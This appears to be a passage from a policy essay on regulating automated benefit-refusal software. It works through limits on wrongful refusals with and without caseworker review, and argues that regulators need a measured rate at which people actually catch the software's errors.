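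The regulator needs one limit for the software alone and another for the software and caseworkers together. It might require the software alone to wrongly refuse no more than 120 people, as the existing process does, and the software and caseworkers together to wrongly refuse no more than 50. The software meets the first limit with 100 wrongful refusals, but 60 remain after caseworkers review them, which exceeds the second. The company would have to reduce the software's wrongful refusals to 83 if caseworkers kept catching them at the measured rate, or to 71 if the regulator cautiously assumed they would catch 30%. Correct refusals that caseworkers wrongly overturn need a separate limit because they cost public money.

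Green's criticism of the Wisconsin court suggests a stricter rule, under which a system that is unacceptable without oversight stays unacceptable with it. That rule is sensible when one missed error could kill someone or do other irreversible harm. When errors are less serious, it could exclude a tool that helps careful people do better work, so the limit for the system alone can be looser than the limit for the system with oversight. But no system should depend on people to catch its errors unless someone has measured how often they do.

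A catch rate of zero is also possible in practice. Staff fall ill, backlogs grow, and in Robodebt's online phase the system could raise a debt without an officer looking at it. The rate can also fall after it is measured. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a theoretical model of liability for AI, assumes that people's ability to override a system decays precisely when the system is good. Whether or not that holds in a particular office, the regulator should ask for a recent measurement that includes the busiest shifts.

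The two steps give the same answer for the office's fraud suspensions. Caseworkers see the flag only after the payment has stopped, so the catch rate before the harm begins is zero. If the regulator cannot accept the number of honest people who would lose their payments, the office has to improve the flag or keep paying until a caseworker has checked it.
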